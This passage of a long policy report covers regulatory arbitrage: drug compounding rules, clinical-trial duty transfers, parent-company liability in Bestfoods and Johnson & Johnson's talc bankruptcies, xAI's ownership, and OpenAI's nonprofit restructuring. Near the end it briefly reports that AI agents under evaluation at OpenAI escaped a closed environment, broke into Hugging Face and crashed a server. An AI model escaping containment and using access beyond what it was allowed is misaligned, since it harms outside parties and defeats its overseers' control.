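Hamburg had asked for stronger rules, with federal standards for any firm that did higher-risk compounding, such as making sterile drugs without a prescription and shipping them across state lines. Congress instead defined an outsourcing facility as one that "has elected to register", so compounders could volunteer for FDA oversight or remain under state supervision, as FDAnews reported at the time.

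This gap is smaller in law than it seems. According to GAO's 2016 report, a compounder that meets the conditions of neither section counts as a conventional manufacturer, so a firm that copied NECC's business today without registering would have all the duties in the last column. But the FDA would have difficulty finding it, because pharmacies under section 503A do not register with the agency or report what they make, and the FDA seldom visits them unless someone complains. Registered firms must pay fees, accept inspections and meet manufacturing standards, so registration is least attractive to the careless firms that the FDA most needs to find.

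In 2013 Hamburg believed that hundreds of firms were shipping supposedly sterile drugs across state lines before receiving a prescription or without one. By April 2016 only 59 outsourcing facilities had registered, and 40 of them had failed to file some or all of the required product reports. After five years there were 73. The law firm Akin Gump reports that Scott Gottlieb, then FDA commissioner, had expected hundreds more, but notes that the law's fees and inspection schedules assumed fewer than 100 facilities. It adds that the number of facilities is a poor guide to how much demand they can meet. Gottlieb (2018) told Congress that the FDA was looking for ways to reduce the burden so that more large pharmacies would register.

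These figures cannot show how many firms still produce in bulk as pharmacies. FDA officials told GAO that they had no good data on who was compounding outside the registered facilities, or how much.

### Weight-loss drugs

Compounders generally may not copy FDA-approved drugs, since a copy would compete with the original without the cost of clinical trials. Shortages are the main exception. An outsourcing facility may make a drug from a bulk ingredient only if the FDA lists the ingredient as clinically needed or lists the finished drug as in shortage.

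From 2022, demand exceeded supply for a group of weight-loss and diabetes drugs that includes semaglutide, sold as Wegovy and Ozempic. Compounders sold their own versions for about $150 to $300 a month, while the branded drugs cost more than $1,000, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Moves to Permanently Close the Door on Compounded GLP-1s* (2026). The FDA later declared the shortages over and set deadlines for compounders to wind down. On April 30, 2026, it proposed keeping semaglutide and two similar drugs, tirzepatide and liraglutide, off the clinical-need list. If it adopts the proposal, outsourcing facilities could make these drugs from bulk ingredients only during another shortage. The comment period ended on June 29, and the FDA then began reviewing the responses, according to the pharmacy boards' association, NABP (2026).

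The main argument for allowing these copies is their lower price, but the FDA treats "clinical need" as separate from cost and supply, according to Frier Levitt's *FDA Proposes to Exclude GLP‑1 Receptor Agonists from the 503B Bulks List* (2026). This is hard on patients who cannot afford $1,000 a month. But a compounder can charge less partly because another company paid to show that the drug works, and fewer companies would pay for trials if anyone could copy the result.

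The proposal does not cover pharmacies under section 503A, as the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding's *FDA moves to exclude three GLP-1s from 503B compounding* emphasizes. A separate rule bars these pharmacies from regularly making what is "essentially a copy" of a commercial drug, which leaves room for argument about small changes. Foley & Lardner's *FDA Clarifies Policies for Pharmacy Compounders of GLP-1 Products* discusses mixtures of semaglutide and vitamin B12, which the FDA may still treat as copies if, among other conditions, patients take them in the same way and the amount of each ingredient is within 10% of the commercial strength. A pharmacy might try to avoid this test by changing the dose by slightly more than 10%.

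The requirement for individual prescriptions is also a weaker limit on volume than it was in 1997. An online clinic can write thousands of prescriptions for the same injection, each for a real patient. In March 2026, the FDA warned 30 telehealth companies over their marketing of compounded weight-loss drugs (Drug Topics, 2026). NECC's lack of prescriptions was good evidence that it was acting as a manufacturer. A pharmacy working with an online clinic could have a valid prescription for every dose and still supply a mass market, which is much closer to regulatory arbitrage than NECC's conduct was.

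### Written transfers of duty in clinical trials

The rules for clinical trials start from the drug being tested. Each trial has a sponsor, usually the company developing it. Federal regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, make the sponsor responsible for choosing qualified investigators, monitoring the trial, keeping it to the agreed plan, and promptly telling the FDA and the investigators about significant new risks.

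Sponsors often pay a contract research organization to do much of this work. Under 21 CFR 312.52 (reproduced in LegalFix's *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization*), a sponsor may transfer any or all of its obligations, but only in writing. If it transfers only some, the document must describe each one, and any obligation not described "shall be deemed not to have been transferred". The contractor must comply with the regulations for each obligation it accepts, and the FDA can take the same action against it as against a sponsor.

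Suppose a sponsor hires a contractor to monitor a trial at 40 hospitals, and the contract doesn't cover reporting side effects. The FDA can act against the contractor for skipping monitoring visits. But the sponsor is still responsible for that reporting, so it has broken the rule if patients fall ill and no one tells the FDA, even if it assumed the contractor would. FDA regulations require the sponsor's application to run the trial to name the contractor and list the obligations transferred, so the agency knows about the arrangement in advance.

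NECC's contaminated steroid was as dangerous to inject as one from a factory, but the duty to follow good manufacturing practice depended on what kind of firm made it. In a clinical trial, by contrast, the duties exist because someone is testing a drug on people. Even if the sponsor divides the work among ten companies, each duty still belongs to one of them or to the sponsor.

However, a duty that follows the product has to be workable for everyone who might make it, and applying the full manufacturer rules to pharmacies would end ordinary compounding. Hamburg's proposal would have avoided this by applying federal standards only to the riskiest kinds of production. The trial rule also depends on the FDA receiving an application before anyone takes the drug, and pharmacies do not file one before they compound. A sponsor-type duty for AI developers would need a checkpoint similar to that application.

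The rule also allows a sponsor to transfer every obligation with a single general statement, so these are not non-delegable duties, which would stay with the sponsor whoever did the work. Claims for damages are a separate matter. In FDAnews' *Sponsors’ Delegation Won’t Transfer Liability to CROs*, the lawyer Elaine Tseng says that sponsors cannot shift their potential liability to contractors by delegating tasks, though this is a lawyer's advice to the industry and not a court ruling. A written list of duties also does not ensure that the company holding them could pay injured patients, which is the central issue in Johnson & Johnson's attempts to move injury claims into a subsidiary.

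## Subsidiaries that hold the liabilities: Johnson & Johnson and xAI

American factories released more toxic waste after the Supreme Court made it harder to charge their parent companies for the cleanup. Johnson & Johnson later tried three times to resolve cancer claims by putting a subsidiary created to hold them into bankruptcy, but courts dismissed all three cases. The same legal rules determine when someone with a claim against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could collect from its owner.

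### When a parent pays for pollution

The US Superfund law makes the owners and operators of a polluted site pay to clean it up. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the federal government and the state of Michigan wanted CPC International to pay for cleaning up a chemical plant that its subsidiary, Ott Chemical, had run. They could hold CPC liable by piercing Ott's corporate veil, which an appeals court had already ruled out, or by showing that CPC had itself operated the plant.

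The Supreme Court defined an operator narrowly in 1998. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) explains that an operator must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", such as waste disposal. CPC's control of Ott was not enough to make it an operator. A parent could meet the test by running the plant itself or jointly with the subsidiary. It could also be liable if one of its employees, with no position at the subsidiary, directed work at the plant. Liability is harder to establish when that person is an officer of both companies, because courts presume that such a person acts for the subsidiary when dealing with its plant.

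The trial court then applied this test to CPC. CPC's environmental affairs director had advised Ott to delay spending on pollution control and not to tell regulators about an expensive treatment option. Ott followed neither piece of advice, and the director never visited the plant. The court considered his involvement normal oversight by a parent, along with CPC's legal advice and its approval of large investments. CPC had also given Ott detailed instructions for making certain chemicals, but Ott's own employees ran the process and Ott charged CPC market prices.

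Kayser-Roth Corporation lost a similar case. One of its officers, who held no position at its subsidiary, played a central role in the subsidiary's environmental decisions and chose to use the chemical that caused the contamination. Cannon and Michaels note that courts mostly judged each of a parent's activities separately and gave little guidance on whether many small interventions could together count as operating a plant.

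### Emissions after the decision

Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent was an operator. Some held a parent liable if it had the power to control the polluting subsidiary, others required that it actually exercise control, and the rest required veil piercing. *Bestfoods* therefore gave parents much more protection in some states and changed little in others.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment, comparing plants in states where parents gained protection with plants in states where the narrow rule already applied. Their data came from mandatory plant reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1994 to 2003 and covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They looked at waste released into the ground because Superfund cleanups focus on it. Their main estimate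 relies on comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that use the same chemicals, so a parent's general financial trouble or a fall in demand for one chemical should not explain the result.

In the five years after the decision, ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. The affected plants also made 15% to 17% fewer waste-reducing changes to their equipment and production processes. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so the plants probably polluted more because they spent less on prevention.

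The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, as Shavell's model of the judgment-proof problem predicts. Investors seem to have understood that the decision mattered to parent companies. The share prices of the parents most exposed to it rose by about 1%, after adjusting for the market, around the time the Supreme Court heard arguments.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the subject, because judges changed the rule and the companies did not choose which states it affected. But the affected plants had done more than the others to prevent pollution before the decision, which could be because of the stricter rule or something else about those states. Plants also report their own emissions, and in nearly 85% of cases they reported no ground pollution for a given chemical and year.

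Pollution rose even though another federal law already regulated how working plants disposed of waste. An industry with fewer safety rules might respond more strongly to a change in liability, though the study cannot show this.

### Handing dangerous work to small firms

*Bestfoods* changed the law for companies that already had subsidiaries. A company can also respond to liability by changing its structure, as Allied Chemical may have done in 1973 when it hired a small firm, Life Sciences Products, to make its pesticide Kepone. Two former Allied employees owned the firm, which bought its raw materials from Allied and sold Allied the finished pesticide.

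Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia, and Kepone dust covered the floor of the Life Sciences plant. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the firm was worth only $32.

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) investigated whether such arrangements were common. Workers exposed to a dangerous substance may not fall ill for decades, and the damages can then be very large. Their employer therefore has a strong reason, and plenty of time, to move the work to a company that will be unable to pay. Ringleb and Wiggins studied small firms that entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, and linked the changes in liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how often small corporations entered risky industries.

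A count of new firms is indirect evidence, because it does not show that a larger company created them or gave them dangerous work. Small firms might have entered these industries for other reasons, such as new technology. Later research also showed that legislatures do not adopt liability rules at random, which complicates comparisons between places or periods with different rules. Alberini and Austin studied chemical spills in US states from 1987 to 1995 and found that states with worse spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. Strict liability appeared to reduce the severity of spills only after they accounted for this.

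Alberini and Austin also found signs that companies were moving risky work to smaller firms, and in 1999 they called the tendency widespread. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* more cautiously suggests that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

By contrast, Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill increased their potential liability. He argues that contractors with few assets take less care and so cause more accidents, some of which the hiring company may have to pay for. Hiring such a contractor saves money only if the company can reliably avoid those claims. The evidence that parent companies take less care when protected from liability is therefore stronger than the evidence that companies commonly restructure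 to get that protection.

### The "Texas two-step"

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) began selling Johnson's Baby Powder, which contained talc, in 1894. In 1978–79 it moved the baby products business into a subsidiary, which promised to cover J&J's costs from claims over the powder. By 2015 another subsidiary, Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc., held the business and the obligation to cover those costs.

Thousands of people later sued, alleging that the talc contained asbestos and had given them cancer. J&J denies that its products contained asbestos or caused the cancers. By 2021 the consumer company had paid $3.5 billion over talc claims and was spending $10 million to $20 million a month on its defense, according to *In re Red River Talc LLC* (2025), a decision of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas.

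J&J's response came to be known as the "Texas two-step", after the division of the company and the bankruptcy that followed:

1. In 2021, the consumer company used a Texas law that allows one company to split into several, called a divisional merger. The old company ceased to exist, and two new ones replaced it.
2. The new consumer company received most of the assets and continued the business. The other company, LTL Management, received the talc claims and a few assets.
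3. J&J and the new consumer company signed a funding agreement with LTL. They promised to pay for its bankruptcy and for a trust to compensate claimants, up to the value of the consumer company.
4. LTL became a North Carolina company and filed for bankruptcy there in October 2021. The court transferred the case to New Jersey.

A bankruptcy filing pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company. The New Jersey court also paused talc suits against J&J and hundreds of other parties that had not filed. Under a special US procedure for asbestos claims, a court can send all present and future claims to a trust if 75% of the claimants who vote accept the plan. J&J could have used this to end the talc litigation while keeping its own business out of bankruptcy.

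The funding agreement made the arrangement easier to defend because it gave LTL access to about $61.5 billion, so LTL was not judgment-proof. If J&J had left LTL with the claims and almost no money, the claimants would have had a strong argument that J&J had put assets beyond their reach, which is a ground for asking a court to undo a transfer.

In January 2023 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the bankruptcy dismissed because this access to money meant LTL was not in financial distress. The court compared the funding agreement to "an ATM disguised as a contract" (Reorg, 2023). It found that LTL's claim on outside money "exceeded any reasonable projections" of what LTL would owe (Kinsley, 2023, *3rd Circuit Rejects Johnson & Johnson's Effort To Set Up Subsidiary*). J&J's wish to settle all the litigation at once did not make up for the lack of distress, according to Justia's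 summary of *In re: LTL Management LLC* (2023).

Hesse, Robertson and Bell (2023), in *2 Takeaways From 3rd Circ.'s J&J Bankruptcy Ruling*, emphasize that the ruling concerned only LTL's finances when it filed. The court did not condemn the division of the company, but its ruling left J&J with a dilemma, because a generous funding agreement kept LTL out of bankruptcy, while a small one would have strengthened the argument that J&J had taken assets from the claimants.

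### The second and third bankruptcies

LTL filed again in April 2023, two hours after the first case formally ended, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. It had replaced the funding agreement with one that required the consumer company, by then called Holdco, to fund the trust but did not require J&J to. Holdco had also transferred its consumer business to its own parent that January. US banks had similarly changed their subsidiaries' legal position by writing new swap contracts without the parent's guarantee.

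LTL now offered about $8.9 billion in present value for all current and future talc claims. The New Jersey judge dismissed the case in July 2023, finding in *LTL Management LLC* that LTL had not shown "imminent" or "immediate" financial distress, though he urged both sides to keep negotiating. A year later, the Third Circuit agreed that a remote chance of insolvency was not enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J's Second Bankruptcy Dismissal Upheld by Third Circuit* (2024).

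For the third attempt, J&J moved to Texas and asked claimants to vote before any bankruptcy filing. The plan covered only ovarian and other gynecological cancers and offered about $8 billion over 25 years, worth $6.45 billion in present value. J&J told voters that it would not divide a company or file again unless 75% of them accepted.

By August 9, 2024, only about 70% had accepted. Ten days later, J&J's subsidiary began another divisional merger anyway. It put the gynecological claims in one company, Red River Talc, and the other talc claims, including those for mesothelioma, in another, Pecos River Talc.

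Meanwhile, J&J was negotiating with a lawyer who shared about 11,000 clients with a firm that had voted against the plan on their behalf. The lawyer agreed to support the plan, and J&J's side agreed to add $1 billion to the trust and $650 million to a separate fund. Red River then filed for bankruptcy and reported 83% support for the plan.

| | First case | Second case | Third case |
|---|---|---|---|
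| Filed | October 2021 | April 2023 | 2024 |
| Company | LTL | LTL | Red River |
| Claims | All talc claims | All talc claims | Ovarian and other gynecological cancers |
| Money | Funding agreement worth about $60 billion | Trust of about $8.9 billion | About $9 billion in total |
| Main reason for dismissal | No financial distress | No immediate financial distress | Invalid votes and releases without consent |

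After a two-week trial, Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan and dismissed the case on March 31, 2025. He found that law firms had cast tens of thousands of votes without hearing from their clients or having authority to vote for them. Thousands of claimants also had too little time to decide.

Another defect was that the plan would have protected hundreds of retailers and Kenvue, the company to which J&J had moved its consumer business, from talc lawsuits without letting claimants opt out. In 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled in the Purdue Pharma case that a bankruptcy plan cannot release such third parties without the claimants' consent. Red River argued for an exception because its plan would pay claims in full, but Lopez refused, according to Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's "Red River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025). He also saw little of the usual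 purpose of a reorganization in the case, since there was "no real company or jobs to save here."

### J&J's case for bankruptcy

J&J had a serious argument that the claimants would do better in bankruptcy. More than 90,000 people had claims, and courts were holding only about ten J&J talc trials a year. At that rate, trying every claim separately would take about 9,000 years. Red River argued that its plan would pay claimants twice what they would ever receive through ordinary lawsuits. A trust can also set aside money for women who have not yet been diagnosed, whereas a series of verdicts and settlements mostly pays those who sue first.

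J&J had also won most of its trials. By its own count, it has won 16 of 17 ovarian cancer cases over 11 years. Lopez agreed that its record was strong, but he noted that many trials and appeals had been on hold since the first bankruptcy. By the time of his trial, only one damages award had survived appeal, but it was for about $2 billion.

The comparison with 90,000 trials makes the tort system look somewhat worse than it is. As opponents of the plan pointed out, companies usually settle mass litigation, and a solvent company can do so without bankruptcy. But a private settlement can't bind people who refuse it or who have not yet fallen ill. J&J needed the bankruptcy court to bind them, so a reliable vote was essential however large the offer was. The three bankruptcy cases also paused lawsuits while pending, and some women with cancer died during the last one.

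Johnson & Johnson (2025) announced on the day of the ruling that it would not appeal. It said it would fight the remaining claims in court rather than settle them, and would reverse about $7 billion it had set aside. By then it had settled 95% of the mesothelioma lawsuits filed against it. In April 2025 the representative of future claimants asked Lopez to reconsider, arguing that the dismissal would make it harder for people who fall ill years from now to recover anything. Lopez refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025).

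J&J's structure therefore resembled arbitrage between two sets of procedures. At least in its first version, it was not an attempt to leave claimants with an empty company. The claims and the group's wealth stayed much the same, but a new subsidiary gave J&J access to a court that could end the litigation for good. The strategy failed because the Third Circuit considered the money behind LTL, and because Lopez examined how the law firms had obtained the votes.

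### xAI and its owners

xAI has changed its legal form several times since Musk founded it. It registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation, with the aim of having a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, reports that xAI quietly gave up this status in May 2024.

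xAI nevertheless continued to call itself a benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI, most recently in May 2025. That spring, Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, still grouped it with OpenAI and Anthropic as a start-up whose structure reflected concerns about AI safety. The change became public only in August 2025.

Benefit-corporation status brings reporting duties but does not make shareholders liable for the company's debts, so little changed for anyone with a claim for damages when xAI gave it up. The later changes of ownership matter more. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in 2026.

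When one company merges into another, the surviving company normally takes on the other's debts and lawsuits. If a buyer instead acquires a company's shares and keeps it as a subsidiary, the subsidiary keeps its own debts and lawsuits, and limited liability protects the buyer. Many mergers have the same result, because the buyer merges a newly created empty company into the target, which survives as a subsidiary. A claimant therefore cannot tell who owes the money from the word "merger" alone. Someone with a claim over X's social network or xAI's chatbot has to find out which legal entity was responsible and whether it still exists.

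A claimant against a separate xAI subsidiary could still reach SpaceX in some circumstances:

| Basis for the claim | What the claimant would have to show | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A promise by SpaceX | A guarantee or funding agreement that covers the debt | J&J's 2021 agreement with LTL |
| SpaceX's own conduct | SpaceX's staff directed the activity that caused the harm | Kayser-Roth |
| Veil piercing | SpaceX abused the subsidiary or ran it as a sham | Rejected for CPC in *Bestfoods* |
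| Transfer of assets | The subsidiary gave up assets and left too little for its creditors | A 2024 class action over J&J's division and the creation of Kenvue |

The claim based on SpaceX's own conduct would be the most natural one after an AI accident, but it is hard to prove, and courts outside pollution law also limit it. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA, Inc.*, one judge called this type of liability "a very narrow exception" and wrote that a parent does not incur it merely by setting general policies and supervising budgets. SpaceX could therefore probably approve xAI's spending on computing and issue a group-wide safety policy without becoming liable. It might be liable if a SpaceX engineer with no position at xAI ordered the release of a model that xAI's staff had found dangerous.

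Musk's decisions would be harder to classify, because he has led both companies. Under *Bestfoods*, a court would presume that he acted for xAI when he made decisions about its models. To rebut that presumption, a claimant would need evidence that he was acting for SpaceX, such as an order that served SpaceX's interests at xAI's expense.

Lenders can ask SpaceX for a guarantee in advance, but people injured by an AI system cannot. If the subsidiary could not pay them, they would have to prove one of the other grounds for holding SpaceX liable, unless lawmakers adopt joint-liability clauses like those in some AI bills.

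## OpenAI: from nonprofit to capped-profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI started as a charity, but charities' legal exemptions never covered the companies that sell ChatGPT. Its charity status added more oversight than it removed, because it gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California authority over OpenAI that they do not have over an ordinary company. In 2024 OpenAI planned to separate its business from the charity, which would have ended most of that authority. It dropped the plan under pressure from both attorneys general.

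### The 2015 charity and the 2019 company

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit controlled by a board of directors. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. Donors such as Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave $38 million in the early years, had no claim on any profits.

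Shareholders can sue directors who misuse a company's money. A charity has no shareholders, so state attorneys general can sue its directors instead. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises OpenAI, because the state's charity law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

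By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors were likely to give, so it set up a capped-profit company that could take investment but remained under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower multiples for later ones. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that in their share of the profits would go to the nonprofit.

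The attorneys general kept their authority over the nonprofit. They also gained some influence over the new company, because the nonprofit's interest in it was a charitable asset that the directors could not give away or sell cheaply.

### What charity status changed in law

| Rule | Effect on the nonprofit | Effect on the commercial companies |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax exemption | No income tax on most charitable income, and donors can deduct gifts | None |
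| Charitable-trust duties | Directors must use its assets for the mission, and attorneys general can enforce this | Indirect, through the nonprofit's stake and control |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Exempt if it is a genuine nonprofit | Apply in full |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Generally exempt | Apply in full above a certain size |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection and competition law against corporations that do business for their own profit or their members' profit. Nonprofit status alone does not exempt an organization. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court let the agency pursue a nonprofit association because it brought substantial economic benefits to its members, dentists in private practice. The FTC did not need this argument for OpenAI, since the capped-profit company plainly existed to earn returns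 for investors. The agency opened a consumer protection investigation of OpenAI in 2023, while the capped-profit structure was still in place.

California's privacy act gives people rights over the data that for-profit businesses hold about them, if the businesses exceed certain thresholds for revenue or the amount of data they handle. It also covers an organization that controls such a business, shares its branding and receives its customers' personal information. OpenAI's nonprofit could therefore have come under the act if the for-profit company had given it data on ChatGPT's users.

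The two exemptions were most useful to OpenAI before 2019, when it mainly published research and had few consumers to protect. It released ChatGPT in 2022 through the commercial side of the group.

Charity law, by contrast, subjected OpenAI to rules that ordinary start-ups do not face. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about OpenAI's dealings with the chip maker Cerebras. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and the board member Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, and the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* puts the companies' contract at $20 billion. According to ArcaMax, the coalition argued that these holdings triggered the procedure in California's nonprofit law for approving a self-dealing transaction. That claim may depend on whether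 California's rules govern the internal affairs of a Delaware nonprofit. OpenAI (2025) noted in a letter to Bonta that an earlier petition from critics had raised the same issue. The coalition could still complain to an official with a duty to protect the charity's assets.

A US private foundation has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year. The OpenAI nonprofit is now named the OpenAI Foundation, but it is a different type of nonprofit and does not have that duty. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of what its stake in OpenAI was worth by that September.

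### The abandoned plan of 2024

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain, a group of OpenAI's critics, later said the plan would make the nonprofit a separate philanthropic organization with no explicit role in AI safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing the plan that October, after news of it came out, and hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help.

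OpenAI said it needed the change to raise money. Its lawyers later argued in court that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race, according to The Decoder (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that the nonprofit would grow along with the business, and that the new form was similar to that of Anthropic and xAI, "except that they do not support a nonprofit". However, xAI had already given up that form.

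Critics thought money could not replace what the charity was giving up. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation asked Bonta to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits that would pursue the purposes OpenAI had "forsaken". Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days.

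OpenAI gained little relief from regulation through its nonprofit, because the nonprofit's exemptions did not extend to its commercial companies. The tax advantage was real, but tiny next to the billions that investors later put in. The best argument that the nonprofit was a form of regulatory arbitrage comes from Musk's side, which holds that OpenAI collected tax-deductible gifts and public goodwill as a charity, then used them to build an ordinary business. Musk's lawyer compared this to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal.

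The 2024 plan fits the definition of arbitrage better than the original charity does. The same staff would have trained the same models, with the same risks, but a charity supervised by the attorneys general would no longer have controlled the business. OpenAI said it needed capital, and no public document shows that it wanted to escape their supervision, but the plan would still have reduced oversight.

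Leaving the nonprofit structure was difficult because a charity's assets stay dedicated to its purpose. The US banks in the swaps case could remove a parent company's guarantee if their clients agreed, but OpenAI had to persuade two attorneys general that the nonprofit would receive fair value for what it gave up, and either could have gone to court. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

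### What changed hands in October 2025

OpenAI completed the revised plan on October 28, 2025. The capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. Microsoft received about 27% of it, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The Foundation received about 26%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. A minority stake the size of Microsoft's can raise questions under merger law.

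The investor in the earlier example would now keep its entire $3 billion share of the profits. The Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps in return for a fixed share of the company, which has value even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the restructuring, accepts that this lets the Foundation spend money sooner. The group valued the stake at close to $200 billion (Not For Private Gain, 2026). The Foundation would lose out if OpenAI were as successful as its founders hoped, because most of the profits above the old caps would then go to shareholders instead.

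The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the power to appoint the company's directors. It could therefore keep control even if new investors reduced its 26% financial stake.

### The attorneys general's terms

Jennings issued a statement that she did not object to the transaction, on conditions. Bonta signed an agreement with the nonprofit, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Most of their terms match:

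| Subject | Term | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Lasts only while the nonprofit holds its Class N stock, which its board may give up |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues" |
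| Model releases | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The committee consists of part-time directors |
| Separate boards | Within a year, the committee's chair and at least one other director must serve only on the nonprofit's board | All the others may serve on both boards |
| Notice | The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state | The attorney general has no veto |
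| Disclosure | The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and its managers must meet Bonta's office every quarter | The memorandum does not say what safety information the report must contain |

The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell its main assets, change its mission or create other shares that can vote for directors. The committee's power to approve safety decisions comes from a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI has not published that contract, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions it covers.

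The most unusual term bars OpenAI's directors from weighing shareholders' interests in safety decisions. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance those interests against the public purpose, and OpenAI's directors may still do so on most other subjects. Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion if the company released it this quarter, but the safety staff want three more months of tests. The directors may not count the lost revenue as a reason to go ahead. They could still argue that an early release serves the mission, for example because OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

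California's terms are enforceable. The parties agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle disputes, and neither can end the memorandum without the other's consent. Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI providing accurate and complete information. The 21 days' notice gives his office time to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and, if necessary, ask a court to stop a transaction.

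None of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs requires OpenAI to carry insurance, hold a minimum amount of capital or have the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation pay for harm the company causes. The Foundation is a shareholder, so limited liability generally protects it from the company's debts. People injured by an OpenAI model have the same claims against the company as they would against any other developer.

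Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. One of them, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", since nothing showed that it had ever made the company follow its values. The memorandum's signature page gives this worry some support, because a lawyer employed by OpenAI OpCo, one of the commercial companies, signed for the nonprofit.

### The first year under the terms

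Testimony in Musk's lawsuit has since weakened Weissman's point. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, said that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that no one at the company had resisted. This shows that the committee has some real influence, but not which models it delayed, for how long or why.

OpenAI met the deadline for a second independent director in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board. The memorandum calls for a "current" director, which Christiano was not, but even *OpenAI Report Card* counts the appointment as compliance. The other nine of the 11 directors also serve on the company's board, where they must usually consider shareholders, while on the nonprofit's board they owe loyalty to the mission. The memorandum requires annual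 training to help them keep the roles apart, which the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

The hardest test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's review, OpenAI's staff had by June 27 traced suspicious behavior by agents to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.

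The review rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with three terms: the rule on safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. Its evidence on resources is fairly good, because the Foundation had hired people for grantmaking but had no publicly known staff to help the safety committee. At trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

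The evidence on safety decisions is weaker. The rule concerns the reasons directors may consider, and a serious accident does not show that anyone put profit first. Staff also seem to have made the decisions to continue testing, and OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about them. A term that depends on directors' reasoning is hard to enforce unless someone outside the company can see their records.

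OpenAI's planned public offering could put more pressure on the arrangement. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the offering until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks, or to make that disclosure a condition. One of its reasons was that many investors would be surprised to learn that a nonprofit controls the company. Not For Private Gain, by contrast, wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the offering.

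### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He asked the court to remove both men from their positions, reverse the conversion, and award more than $180 billion in damages, according to Capital Brief. OpenAI answered that his donations had come with no conditions.

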